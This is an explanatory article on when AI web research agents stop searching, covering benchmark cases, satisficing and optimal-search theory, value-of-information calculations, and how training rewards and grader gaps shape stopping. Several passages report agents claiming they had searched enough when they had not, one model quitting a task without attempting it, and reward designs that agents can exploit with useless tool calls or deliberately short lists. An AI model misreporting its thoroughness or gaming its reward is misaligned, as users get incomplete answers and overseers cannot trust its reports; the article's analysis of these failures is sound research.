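# Premature stopping and satisficing in AI web research agents

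## How a web research agent works and where it stops

A web research agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching the web, opening pages and reasoning about what it found. OpenAI's Deep Research is a well-known example, and ordinary chat assistants do the same on a smaller scale when they look something up. Search engines don't show when nothing relevant remains to be found, so something else must determine when the agent stops searching and answers. The model may have learned this stopping rule in training, a developer may have written it into the instructions, or the surrounding software may impose it. Stopping too soon leaves the user with an answer based on partial evidence, while stopping too late wastes time and money on pages that don't change the answer.

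### One request, from query to answer

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 research questions for testing such agents. In one, a person choosing small countries for a case study on vaccination wants every country with a population between 1 and 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. The agent must use the World Bank's figures for 2023, exclude any country without immunization data for that year, and reply with only a comma-separated list.

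Suppose an agent takes on this task. It sends a query, perhaps "World Bank population 2023 by country", and gets a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. It opens the most promising page, reads a population table and notes the countries in range. It then sends a second query for life expectancy and a third for immunization. For one candidate, the agent finds no immunization figure. Either the World Bank has none for 2023 and the country must be excluded, or the figure is on a page the agent has not reached and the country may belong on the list. The agent has to determine which is true before it can write the list, a problem Gupta and colleagues describe as telling evidence of absence from absence of evidence.

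A web research agent runs in a simple loop, which Liu and Zhu (2026) describe for the six agents they studied in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. At each step, the model receives the question and all its earlier reasoning, actions and results, then produces new reasoning and an action. If the action is a tool call, the result is added to the history and the loop repeats. If the action is an answer, the run ends. The model therefore decides at each step whether to keep searching or answer, and an agent of this basic kind has no separate component that checks whether the work is complete. The step-by-step record of a run is called its trace.

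Three decisions in the loop affect how thorough the answer will be, and the first is whether to search at all. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it can rely on stable knowledge, such as mathematics or established facts. OpenAI also lets the model decide by default, but developers can require a search. A model could name some small countries from memory, but it is unlikely to recall the World Bank's 2023 immunization figure for each of them reliably.

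Then the agent must decide how much of a source to read. OpenAI's tool lets its reasoning models run a search, open a page, or look for something within a page. In Liu and Zhu's set-up, a search returned five results with snippets of at most 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and a separate action fetched the full document. Their agents ran a median of 14 to 33 searches per question, depending on the model, but opened a median of one to three documents, so most of what they read was snippets. Even an opened page may be incomplete, because the tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* cuts off any content beyond a limit that the developer can set. If an alphabetical table of countries were cut off halfway, the vaccination study would lose half the countries without warning.

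Finally, the agent must decide when to answer. This is very easy in Anthropic's sample run, where the model is asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, runs one search, finds an encyclopedia entry and replies with a citation. Anthropic says that finding a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while comparisons and research across many entities take ten or more. The vaccination request is research across many entities, and the agent cannot tell from any single result that its list is complete.

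### Four things that can end a search

An agent may stop because the model itself chooses to. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on 100 automated research tasks rather than web searches, documents a stark case. The model qwen3.7-max sketched a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended its turn after about 65 seconds, without writing or running an experiment. Nothing in the record suggests that a limit cut it off. Such choices are usually less obvious. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents that includes a review of 200 runs, failed runs often ended with a product that met the buyer's hard requirements after the agent had compared only a few visible options. This is satisficing, taking the first option that meets a fixed standard. The agents frequently stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so the statement is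 a poor guide to whether they had.

An instruction in the prompt can also lead the model to stop searching. A developer may tell the model how many steps it has, what each call costs, or under what condition it should answer. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried all three on agents whose search tool they had deliberately broken. When the prompt stated a budget of eight actions and kept a running counter, the smaller models began to answer, but 51–79% of their answers came on the last action. Such an instruction influences when the model stops but doesn't force it to stop, because stopping still depends on the model following the instruction.

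The harness, the software that runs the model's tools, can impose limits that the model cannot override. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of searches in a turn. A direct search beyond the cap returns an error, and failed searches count towards the cap. Liu and Zhu cut off every run at 128 turns or 150 minutes. OpenAI applies a standard cap to the amount of text that searches can return during a run, and it advises developers to lift the cap only for demanding research that might otherwise stop there. A harness can also make an agent keep searching. In the system that *Harness-Search* (2026) presents, when the agent tries to finish, a second component tries to write the answer from the evidence so far. If the evidence falls short, that component identifies what is missing and sends the agent back to search.

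Finally, the agent can run out of space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The whole history of the run has to fit in this window. OpenAI limits the window for web search to 128,000 tokens, even where the underlying model accepts more. Each search adds snippets, which made up 66–85% of the text in the windows of Liu and Zhu's six agents. One of these agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, overwhelmingly because the window overflowed, and often after it had retrieved a document that it could have derived the answer from.

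Developers have several ways to keep an agent working when its context window fills up. *ACM* (2026) gives the agent a tool for compressing its own history and warns it in the prompt that the conversation ends immediately once the window is full. In *QUEST* (2026), a separate model condenses the history when usage passes a threshold, and the agent continues in a fresh window. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes an agent with a window of only about 16,000 tokens, which restarts each time with just the question and its own saved notes. The crudest method is to delete the oldest text, but *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that this can remove constraints that still apply. Summaries can cause problems too. In the experiments of *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), they made models answer more readily and less accurately, so a method meant to prevent forced stops can lead to more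 voluntary ones.

The right fix depends on which of the four causes ended the run. If a run ends at the tenth search because the developer allowed only ten, its length is not evidence about the model's judgment, and retraining the model would be the wrong fix. The causes can also combine, since an agent that knows about a limit may answer long before reaching it.

### How developers train these agents

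Training usually begins with imitation. Developers collect traces of a stronger model working through research questions and adjust their own model until it tends to produce the same next step in the same situation. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), for example, used traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 for short-answer questions and from GPT-5 for open-ended reports. Each trace shows where the stronger model stopped, so the model trained on it presumably learns to stop at similar points, just as it learns to phrase queries in a similar way.

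The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions itself, usually several times each, and an automatic check scores every attempt. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on the final answer. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, however many searches the agent ran and whether it found the answer in a source or guessed it.

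Some developers subtract a penalty from the reward for each tool call. If the penalty is *c* and the agent makes *n* calls, a correct run receives 1 − *cn*. With a penalty of 0.02, a correct answer receives 0.9 after five calls and 0.6 after twenty. A fixed penalty applies equally to useful and useless searches. *SAAS* (2026) proposes choosing which searches to penalize by comparing attempts at the same question with search switched on and off. It also trains reasoning before introducing the search penalties, because a model penalized too early can learn to get reward by hardly searching.

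Reinforcement learning can make agents less likely to answer too early but more likely to fail to answer when they have good evidence. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) labelled the evidence at each turn by whether it was clear and whether it was sufficient. The base model without this training, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, gave a final answer without ever having reached evidence that was both clear and sufficient in 63.1% of its traces. For agents trained with reinforcement learning, the figure was 35.3%. The rate of failing to answer despite good evidence rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. These models are small by present standards, and the rates should not be carried over to current products.

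### Early stops, late stops and failures that resemble them

Premature stopping means ending the search when another step would be worth more to the user than the time and money it would take. Over-searching means continuing when further steps would be worth less than the time and money they take. A step's worth depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the user's decision from learning something before deciding. Both premature stopping and over-searching are judged by what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible stop that turns out badly is not premature. These definitions are also stricter than the measure Shao and colleagues used, which counts every answer given on weak evidence, even where another search would have found nothing better.

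In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, clearly over-searched when its search tool was broken. On 284 questions, it judged five results in a row useless. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right, so it often had a usable answer within reach. Without being forced to answer, it answered only one of the 284 and searched until its budget ran out on the rest. The basic prompt had not mentioned a budget, so this persistence is partly excusable.

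Shallow reading means relying on search snippets or part of a page when the relevant information is deeper in the source. An agent can run many searches and still read shallowly. For example, it might take a country's 2021 immunization rate from a snippet when the full page gives the 2023 rate.

All three can produce a wrong or incomplete answer, but so can other kinds of failure, and the answer alone seldom shows which one occurred. Bad queries are the most common source of confusion. Liu and Zhu sorted wrong answers by whether the agent had ever retrieved a document sufficient to derive the right one. Five of their six agents had failed to retrieve such a document in more than half of these cases. The unsuccessful runs were about two to three times as long as the successful ones, so the agents had kept searching rather than giving up early, but their queries did not lead to the evidence.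 Telling them to search longer would mostly have produced more such queries.

An agent can also misread the question. In one of Liu and Zhu's examples, the correct answer was the state bird of Idaho. GLM 5.1 thought a clue about a neighboring country allowed for a foreign location, settled on a state in India, and named a Himalayan bird after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 found the right bird after 37, so the number of searches did not indicate which answer was correct.

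It is harder to classify a stop when the agent cannot read a source. Gupta and colleagues report that GPT-5 Pro, asked about the punctuality of American airports, found an Excel file that supposedly held all the data, said that it could not open the file, and stopped. This was a tool failure, but the stop also looks premature, because Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent encountered the same data, went on to other sources and got the answer partly right.

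An agent can also draw the wrong inference from adequate evidence, and more searching would not fix that. Another example from Gupta and colleagues asked which botanists with papers in a particular Oxford collection had never held a certain professorship. GPT-5 Pro identified the botanists but failed to filter them. Gupta and colleagues call this a stopping failure, which is right if the agent never looked up who had held the professorship. If it had those names and did not use them, the error was in its reasoning. A third example, in which the Gemini agent estimated freight tonnages it could not find, is ambiguous in the same way, because another query might or might not have found them. Telling which kind of failure occurred in either case would require the trace, and the benchmark scores only the final answer.

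Unlike a benchmark, a user usually has no list of correct answers to compare with, so a list of countries that lacks one qualifying member looks the same as a complete one. The person who asked for the vaccination study had even requested no additional text. Citations are of limited help. OpenAI states that the citations within an answer show only the most relevant references, while developers can request a separate field that lists every address the model consulted. That field lets a reader check where the agent looked, but it cannot include the page with the missing country if the agent never searched for it.

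## When further searching is worth its cost

A person who asks for a list of countries usually can't see that one is missing, so the agent must judge for them whether another search is worthwhile. That depends on how much time and money the search would take, how likely it is to change the answer, and how much the change would matter to the person. Economists and statisticians studied this trade-off long before web agents existed, mostly for house sellers, shoppers and job seekers, and much of what they found also applies to agents.

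### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to theories in which people know all their options, rank every outcome and pick the best. He saw no evidence that anyone performs such calculations when making complex choices. He proposed instead a decision-maker who examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets an aspiration level, a standard that separates satisfactory options from unsatisfactory ones. Simon named this strategy satisficing in a 1956 follow-up paper. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs recount in *Satisficing* (2022) that he showed there how an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by using it.

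Simon's main example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon argued that they may have to accept or refuse the $16,000 before knowing whether a better offer will come. He added that quality above the standard is sometimes worth little, in which case treating all satisfactory options alike does little harm.

Simon expected the standard to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. A searcher who keeps failing can also look for options outside the original set, and Simon associated persistence with doing this more and lowering the standard less. Similarly, a web research agent that can't find a country's 2023 immunization rate can try another database or settle for the 2021 figure.

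In an appendix, Simon worked out the lowest price the house seller should accept if the seller knew the odds of every future day's offers. That price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well afterwards. So an optimizing seller also takes the first offer that beats a threshold, but needs virtually complete information about future offers to set it. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high threshold and adjusts it as offers come in.

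Satisficing is therefore not in itself a fault in an agent. Whether the shopping agents in *CAVEAT* stopped too soon depends on how much better the next option was likely to be and how much effort it would have taken to look.

### The reservation value

Artinger and colleagues credit George Stigler's 1961 paper *The Economics of Information* with making search a popular topic in economics. The basic idea is that, for a shopper comparing prices, another store is worth visiting only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of going there.

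Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem for sources that differ from one another. His searcher, Pandora, faces a set of closed boxes. Each box costs some amount *c* to open and holds a reward *x*, whose odds she knows in advance. She may open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only the best reward. For each box, Weitzman defined a reservation price *z*, the value of an option in hand that would leave her indifferent between stopping and opening that box. If opening a box takes no time, *z* is the solution of

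*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

where E means the expected value. The right-hand side is the average improvement on *z* that the box offers, counting zero whenever the box turns out no better. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price next. She should stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

Suppose, for example, that each option has a quality score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and that each look takes effort worth 2 points. With a score of *y* in hand, another look improves it by (100 − *y*)²/200 on average. That is 4.5 points at a score of 70, so the searcher should go on, and 0.5 points at a score of 90, so the searcher should stop. The average improvement equals the effort at a score of 80, which is the reservation value. If each look took effort worth 8 points instead, the reservation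 value would fall to 60, even though the options were just as good.

If a source either supplies an answer worth *R*, with probability *p*, or supplies nothing, its reservation value is *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of opening it. For example, a page that costs $1 to open and has a one-in-four chance of supplying a $10 answer has a reservation value of $6. An agent should open the page if its fallback answer is worth $5, but not if that answer is worth $7.

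Reservation values also determine the order of search, which can be counterintuitive. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop a technology called alpha at a cost of 15, which will save 100 or 55 with equal probability. It can also develop omega at a cost of 20, which takes longer and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. After discounting for delay, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the best plan starts with omega, because the firm won't need alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop it if omega fails. This plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is small, but the same reasoning applies to research. It may be better for an agent to try the official dataset that would settle the question, even if the file probably won't open, before a news article that will certainly be of some use.

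### When a fixed standard is optimal

If all the boxes are alike, Pandora knows the odds, and she can always go back to an earlier reward, then every box has the same reservation price. Her best policy is to take the first reward that exceeds it, so satisficing with the right standard is optimal. Lehrer and Li (2026) explain why in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*. The best reward found so far can only improve, so the expected gain from opening another box can only shrink.

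A fixed standard for stopping is no longer optimal when the sources differ. Pandora opens the most promising boxes first, so the reward that is good enough to end the search falls as she goes. Search results are in roughly this order if the search engine ranks them well, so an agent may well be right to stop before opening the thirtieth result with an answer that would have been too weak to justify skipping the first.

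A cutoff rule can also fail when the searcher learns about the odds while searching, a problem Lehrer and Li study. In a constructed example, every offer in a poor market is 10, while offers in a rich market are 12 or 100 with equal probability. The searcher doesn't know which market this is, and another look costs 5. A searcher who sees 10 knows the market is poor and should stop. One who sees 12 knows it is rich and should look again, because the expected gain is 44 before the cost of looking. No fixed cutoff can accept 10 and refuse 12, as the right policy does here. A cutoff rule usually isn't optimal when learning is unrestricted, but Lehrer and Li show that, under mild conditions, it becomes optimal again if the searcher sees exact values only for improvements and otherwise learns only that the look produced nothing better.

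When an agent's second source contradicts its first, the agent has more reason to keep searching, even though it has more evidence than before, because the conflict makes its current answer less likely to be right. An agent that always stops after two sources would stop in these cases too, although checking a third source has become more valuable.

Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize". For example, it doesn't account for binding deadlines or for learning from one source about related ones. A more basic limitation for web research is that Pandora keeps only one reward. The vaccination study described earlier requires every country that qualifies, so an agent that has found Estonia still has to find Mauritius.

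Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people use standards of this kind. Participants chose among sums of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions that took effort to work out. Because a final choice reveals little about how a person reached it, participants also indicated their preferred option as they went along. Caplin and Dean, who describe the method, rewarded these interim choices so that participants had a reason to keep them up to date. Most participants examined the options one by one, switched when they found a better one, and stopped when they reached a value above their standard, so they often missed the best option.

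The participants' standards fell when the sums were longer, as the theory predicts, because checking each option then took more effort. But their standards also rose when there were more options, which the theory does not predict when the options are alike. People followed the form of the optimal rule more closely than its numerical values.

A record of what someone looked at can also reveal satisficing. Dean (2017) derives two predictions in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*. A satisficer should choose the last option it examined, unless it has examined them all, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether it keeps searching. Both predictions would be easy to check in an agent's trace. If an agent opens nine product pages and recommends the third, it was not taking the first product that met a fixed standard.

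### The value of checking an answer

Web agents often face a different decision from Pandora's, because they already have an answer and must decide whether to check it. Decision theory has two measures for this. Let *u*(*a*, *ω*) be the value to the user of taking action *a* when the truth is *ω*. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the average gain from learning the truth before acting:

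EVPI = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *ω*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *ω*)]

In the first term, the user learns the truth and then picks the best action, while in the second the user must pick one based on current beliefs. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) uses this measure to decide when a person reading a long list of search results should stop. If even perfect information is worth no more than the effort of reading the next document, the reader should certainly stop.

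Real searches give imperfect information. The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the average gain from seeing one particular piece of evidence *y*, such as a page or the result of a check:

EVSI = E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *ω*) given *y*]] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *ω*)]

Here the user sees *y*, revises the odds, and picks the best action. EVSI cannot exceed EVPI. EVSI is zero if no possible result would change what the user does, even if the page is relevant to the topic.

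Suppose an agent's answer is right with probability 0.8 (the numbers in this example are invented). A wrong answer costs the user *V* dollars. Each check costs $1 and finds an existing error with probability 0.6, even if earlier checks missed it. Checks never raise false alarms, and correcting an error once it is found costs nothing.

Perfect information would be worth 0.2*V*, since the answer is wrong one time in five. The first check is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × *V*, or 0.12*V*. If it finds nothing, then either the answer was right all along, which has probability 0.8, or it was wrong and the check missed the error, which has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability that the answer is wrong is now 0.08/0.88, or about 0.091. The second check is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.091 × *V*, or 0.0545*V*. In general, after *n* clean checks the probability of an error is

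0.2 × 0.4ⁿ / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4ⁿ)

and the next check is worth 0.6*V* times that. The table gives the results for three users with different amounts at stake.

| Clean checks so far | Probability that the answer is wrong | Value of the next check | *V* = $5 | *V* = $50 | *V* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.1200*V* | $0.60 | $6.00 | $120.00 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.0545*V* | $0.27 | $2.73 | $54.55 |
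| 2 | 3.8% | 0.0231*V* | $0.12 | $1.15 | $23.08 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.0094*V* | $0.05 | $0.47 | $9.45 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.0038*V* | $0.02 | $0.19 | $3.82 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.0015*V* | $0.01 | $0.08 | $1.53 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.0006*V* | less than $0.01 | $0.03 | $0.61 |

A check is worthwhile if its value exceeds $1. The user with $5 at stake should want no checks, the user with $50 should want up to three, and the user with $1,000 up to six. These are maximums because the agent stops checking as soon as it finds an error. Each clean check lowers the value of the next, so once a check isn't worthwhile, later ones won't be either.

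Applying the same stopping rule to every user can be expensive. For the $50 user, the expected total cost of checks and remaining errors is $10.00 with no checks, $5.00 with one, $3.35 with up to three and $5.17 with up to six. Allowing six checks removes nearly every error but leaves this user slightly worse off than one check would. For the $1,000 user, stopping at three instead of six raises the expected cost from about $6 to about $15.50. An agent can rarely determine *V*, and a training reward may penalize errors equally for all users.

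The example treats the checks as independent, which overstates the value of a second check when they overlap. Web pages copy from one another, and a rephrased query often returns the same results. If the second check only repeats the first, it can't catch anything the first missed, so its value is zero instead of 0.0545*V*. A trace with ten such searches would look thorough, even though the searches after the first added nothing.

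### Judging a stop by what was known

The number of wrong answers is a poor measure of how often an agent stops too soon. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 questions, each with $50 at stake, and follows the best policy on all of them. About 13 wrong answers will get through three clean checks. Another check might have caught some of these, but none of the stops was premature, because given what the agent knew at the time, a fourth check was worth 47 cents and cost a dollar. An agent that never checks anything will get about 800 of the same questions right, though all 1,000 of its stops are premature. Lehrer and Li likewise allow only stopping rules that use the information available at the time.

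An agent's decision to stop is better judged by what the evidence in its trace supported than by the agent's own confidence. Suppose an agent believes that its answer to a $50 question is 95% likely to be right when the evidence supports only 80%. By its own estimate, the first check is worth $1.50 and the second only 62 cents, so it checks once and stops. That is sensible given the agent's estimate, but given what the evidence supported, it stopped two checks early. If the agent's confidence were the standard, it could justify any stop by being sure enough of its answer.

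If an agent searched so poorly that each check had only a 10% chance of finding an error, the first check would be worth exactly $1 to the $50 user, and the agent would lose nothing by skipping it. The user would have good reason to want a better searcher, but not a longer search from this one. Simon similarly distinguished the question of how to behave rationally within given limits from the question of how to raise those limits, though he added that the two viewpoints are not completely different.

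### Relevant documents and better decisions

Most stopping rules for document screening aim at recall, the share of all relevant documents that the reader has found. Fletcher and Stevenson trace this to litigation, where one side may have to hand over relevant documents to the other. But someone deciding whether to file a patent application needs only one earlier document that describes the invention to decide against filing. Finding more such documents would not make that decision more correct.

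Fletcher and Stevenson tested the difference on 1,000 patent cases. Half were real applications that had failed because of earlier inventions, and half were simulated cases with no such obstacle. They scored each stopping rule by net utility, which is the payoff from the final decision minus 0.001 for each document read. The possible gains and losses from the decision added up to 1, and perfect decisions with no reading would earn 0.25 on average.

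In the setting that required the strongest evidence before abandoning an application, a reader using the simplest of the proposed stopping rules read an average of 3.4 documents and found 7.9% of the relevant ones. The decision was right 89.1% of the time, and the net utility was 0.225. With QBCB, a rule that certifies recall statistically, the reader read 2,148 documents and always decided correctly. But reading them reduced utility by 2.148, far more than any decision added, so the net utility was −1.898.

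That comparison depends heavily on the cost of reading each document. If reading one takes $5 of someone's time, a cost of 0.001 implies that the possible gains and losses add up to just $5,000. With much more money at stake, an 11% error rate would be hard to defend, and a longer search would be worth its cost.

The rule itself is also flawed. Under it, the reader continues as long as the probability that the next document is relevant, multiplied by the EVPI, exceeds the cost. Fletcher and Stevenson justify this by claiming that the next document can't be worth more than that product. The claim fails whenever the reader would otherwise file and a single relevant document would reverse the decision. In that case, the EVPI and the probability that the next document is relevant both include the probability that an earlier invention exists, so the product counts it twice.

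In the illustration above, the rule would value the first check at 0.12 × 0.2*V*, or 0.024*V*, when its true value is 0.12*V*. The $50 user would get one check instead of three, and the $1,000 user two instead of six. Fletcher and Stevenson's simplest rule is biased towards stopping early, but their measured results still stand because they scored every rule on actual payoffs and costs.

The other test involved medical reviews, where the reader decides whether to adopt a diagnostic test based on whether its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, exceeds 75%. No single study is enough to decide this. One more study may be too weak to change the decision even when ten more together would, so a reader who judges the value of documents one at a time can stop too soon. A version of the rule that values documents in batches did better in the strictest setting, with a net utility of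 0.223 against 0.188.

Web research has many cases of this kind. At the start of the vaccination study, for example, no single search can produce the list, because the agent has to combine population, life expectancy and immunization figures. If an agent searched only when the next search would be useful by itself, it might never begin.

In the same experiment, a crude rule did better than careful calculation when the decision-maker was willing to adopt a test on weak evidence. Reading a fixed 100 documents gave a net utility of 0.236, while the batch rule gave 0.196 after 557 documents. Users of GRLStop, a stopping rule trained with rewards for reaching recall targets, read over 6,000 documents. They found every relevant document and always made the right decision, but their net utility was negative in every setting.

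These readers worked down a fixed list, with probabilities estimated from labelled examples. A web agent has no such estimates for most questions, so the value of continuing is harder to calculate. It is also often higher, because the agent can rewrite a query that isn't working. Recall is still a reasonable target for some requests. The person planning the vaccination study wants all the qualifying countries, so each one the agent misses makes the answer less useful.

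### How people stop

People don't follow the optimal rules exactly either. Artinger and colleagues report that participants in search experiments consistently fail to choose the option a fully informed person would choose, but generally choose the best option they have seen. When they can learn from experience, they come close to the optimal stopping rule.

Some searches may seem to stop too soon only because we judge them against the wrong goal. In the classic secretary problem, a searcher sees candidates in random order, can't return to earlier ones, and wants the single best. The best strategy is to pass over the first 37% and then take the first candidate who beats all of them. Participants in experiments tend to stop sooner. But Artinger and colleagues cite work by Todd and Miller showing that a searcher who wants a good candidate on average, not necessarily the very best, should search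 less.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked participants' eye movements while they chose among sets of options under time pressure. The participants were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their rule for when to stop searching combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

According to Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011), in *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, the evidence strongly suggests that the lowest wage a job seeker will accept declines as the search goes on. Widely used models imply that it should stay constant. Simon had expected something close to this decline in someone who keeps failing to find a satisfactory option.

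All of these people were choosing among options, which is simpler than deciding whether a body of evidence answers a question. The laboratory searchers also had a limited set of possibilities, whereas a web agent doesn't know what pages exist or what they might contain. Artinger and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate the optimal rule under this kind of uncertainty, so the only fair test of a simple rule is how it performs against other rules.

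Almost all online used-car dealers, for example, set a high price, hold it for a fixed period and then cut it, usually by a set amount, until the car sells. They adapt this rule to their circumstances without calculating the odds of future offers. They cut the price sooner where there are more people and more competing dealers, because a car that hasn't sold after a few weeks in a busy market is probably too expensive.

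## How a training reward turns into a stopping rule

A web research agent learns when to stop from the scores of its practice runs, and a developer chooses the formula for those scores. Any such formula favors some stopping rule, which can be worked out with a little algebra. Only experiments can show whether a trained agent follows that rule.

### The threshold in the formula

Suppose a run scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a charge of λ for each search. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right if the agent stops now, and *q* the average probability if it runs one more search first. The charges for past searches are the same either way, so stopping is worth *p* and searching once more is worth *q* − λ. Searching is better when

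*q* − *p* > λ

The best policy therefore keeps searching as long as the next search raises the probability of being right by more than λ. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this rule in *Scores Are Not Decisions* for software that decides how many tools to give an agent before it starts work. When the choice is between stopping and adding one more tool, the tool is worth adding only if its expected gain is at least λ times its cost.

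When each search adds less than the one before, the agent can decide whether to stop by considering only the next search. When searches are useful only together, as at the start of the vaccination study, the agent should compare their total gain with their total penalty.

A wrong answer costs the user *V* dollars, and a search costs *c* dollars. Another search is worthwhile when *V*(*q* − *p*) > *c*, or *q* − *p* > *c*/*V*. The agent's threshold, λ, matches the user's only if λ = *c*/*V*. A developer who chooses λ therefore implicitly sets the cost of a wrong answer at *c*/λ dollars for every question.

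In the earlier checking example, the answer starts out 80% likely to be right and each check costs $1. If the first four checks all come back clean, they raise the probability of being right by 0.12, 0.055, 0.023 and 0.009 in turn. With λ = 0.02, the agent makes up to three checks. That is right for the user with $50 at stake, since $1/0.02 = $50. The user with $5 at stake would want no checks, and making up to three raises the expected total cost of checks and remaining errors from $1.00 to $2.78. The user with $1,000 at stake would want up to six, so three are too few. The agent has made no mistake in any of these cases, because a limit of three checks earns it the highest expected reward whatever the user has at stake.

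### Charges in published rewards

Developers often make the penalty for tool calls depend on the length of the run. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains an agent to plan chemical syntheses rather than search the web, but its reward is a clear example. The first 20 calls to a prediction model carry no penalty, and each later call subtracts 0.02 from the reward, up to a total of 0.3. A run reaches that cap at 35 calls, so the penalty discourages calls 21 through 35 but not later ones.

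The penalty for long searches can also be very small. *Harness-1* (2026) trains a search agent with a penalty that starts at 20 turns and never exceeds 0.02, and with a bonus of 1 tied to the final answer. If 0.02 is the maximum for the whole run, a long search raises the expected reward whenever it increases the chance of the bonus by more than two percentage points.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a limited bonus for tool calls instead of a penalty, because an agent may need to try several phrasings before it finds the evidence. Only runs whose answers earn some reward receive the bonus, and repetitive runs lose points. But until the bonus reaches its limit, an agent with a right answer can still increase its reward by making useless calls, as long as they don't look repetitive.

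Other rewards penalize only searches beyond the minimum. For questions that need a search, *SAAS* finds the correct attempt with the fewest searches and penalizes other correct attempts for any searches beyond that number. *AutoSearch* (2026) similarly defines the optimal depth as the fewest retrieval steps needed to answer correctly. These rewards don't penalize searches that the agent needs to find an answer, but they treat every search that confirms a right answer as surplus. The minimum is known only in hindsight, and the agent has to decide whether to stop while its answer may still be wrong. In the checking example, the first answer is right 80% of the time, so most checks would count as surplus, even though the $50 user should want up to three.

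### Errors that the grader misses

The algebra so far assumes a grader that catches every error. Suppose it catches only half, and the agent's checks are equally likely to find the errors it catches and the ones it misses. Each check then adds half as much to the expected score: 0.06, 0.027 and 0.012. With λ still at 0.02, the same agent now stops after two checks. In general, if the grader catches a share *d* of errors, the agent's threshold for real improvements rises from λ to λ/*d*. Here it rises to 0.04, which would be right for a user with $25 at stake.

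The loss here is small, because the $50 user's expected cost rises only from $3.35 to $3.48. It is larger if the grader misses one kind of error and finding that kind takes a different sort of work. For example, if a grader compares claims with search snippets, opening the full page to find a correction adds no reward, so the agent has no reason to do it even if it takes little effort.

Graders often miss omitted facts. For example, a grader might check whether each country on the vaccination list qualifies, but not whether any are missing. If the agent has found Estonia but not Mauritius, searching for Mauritius can't raise its score, and adding another country risks lowering it. The agent therefore scores best by stopping with a short list of safe entries. *Harness-1* avoids this by rewarding recall and weighting it above precision. Measuring recall requires a list of everything relevant,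 which is available for a constructed training question but seldom for a real request.

### No charge, and discounting

With an outcome reward and no charge, λ is zero, so any search that might improve the answer is worth running. In the checking example, the gain shrinks with every clean check but never reaches zero, so the agent should keep checking until it finds an error or reaches the turn limit. With a limit of ten checks, it would spend an average of $8.33 checking an answer worth $5. The turn limit has become the stopping rule, though the developer may have chosen it only to control computing costs.

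There is some evidence that an outcome reward alone can lead agents to search longer than they need to. When *SAAS* trained an agent with only this reward, the share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to about half. *GEM* (2025) reports that developers using GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same question, adjusted the maximum number of turns to make their agents efficient. In practice, an agent may still have reason to stop before the limit, for example if extra pages mislead it or fill its context window.

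Some methods also discount later rewards. Suppose a right answer after *T* steps scores γ^*T*, with γ slightly below 1. If the current answer has probability *p* of being right and one more search would change that to *q*, the search is worthwhile when γ*q* > *p*. The required gain is therefore proportional to *p*. With γ = 0.95, an agent whose answer is 90% likely to be right should search again only if that adds more than about 4.7 percentage points, while an agent at 10% needs a gain of just over half a point.

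Discounting therefore favors persistence when the agent's current answer is poor and the next search might help a little. But it severely reduces the reward for questions that need many steps before any answer is possible. Suppose the agent can guess at once with a 40% chance of being right, or run 20 searches and be certain. With γ = 0.95, a certain answer after 20 searches is worth 0.36, less than the 0.40 expected from guessing. With a penalty of 0.02 per search and no discount, it would be worth 0.60, so the agent should search.

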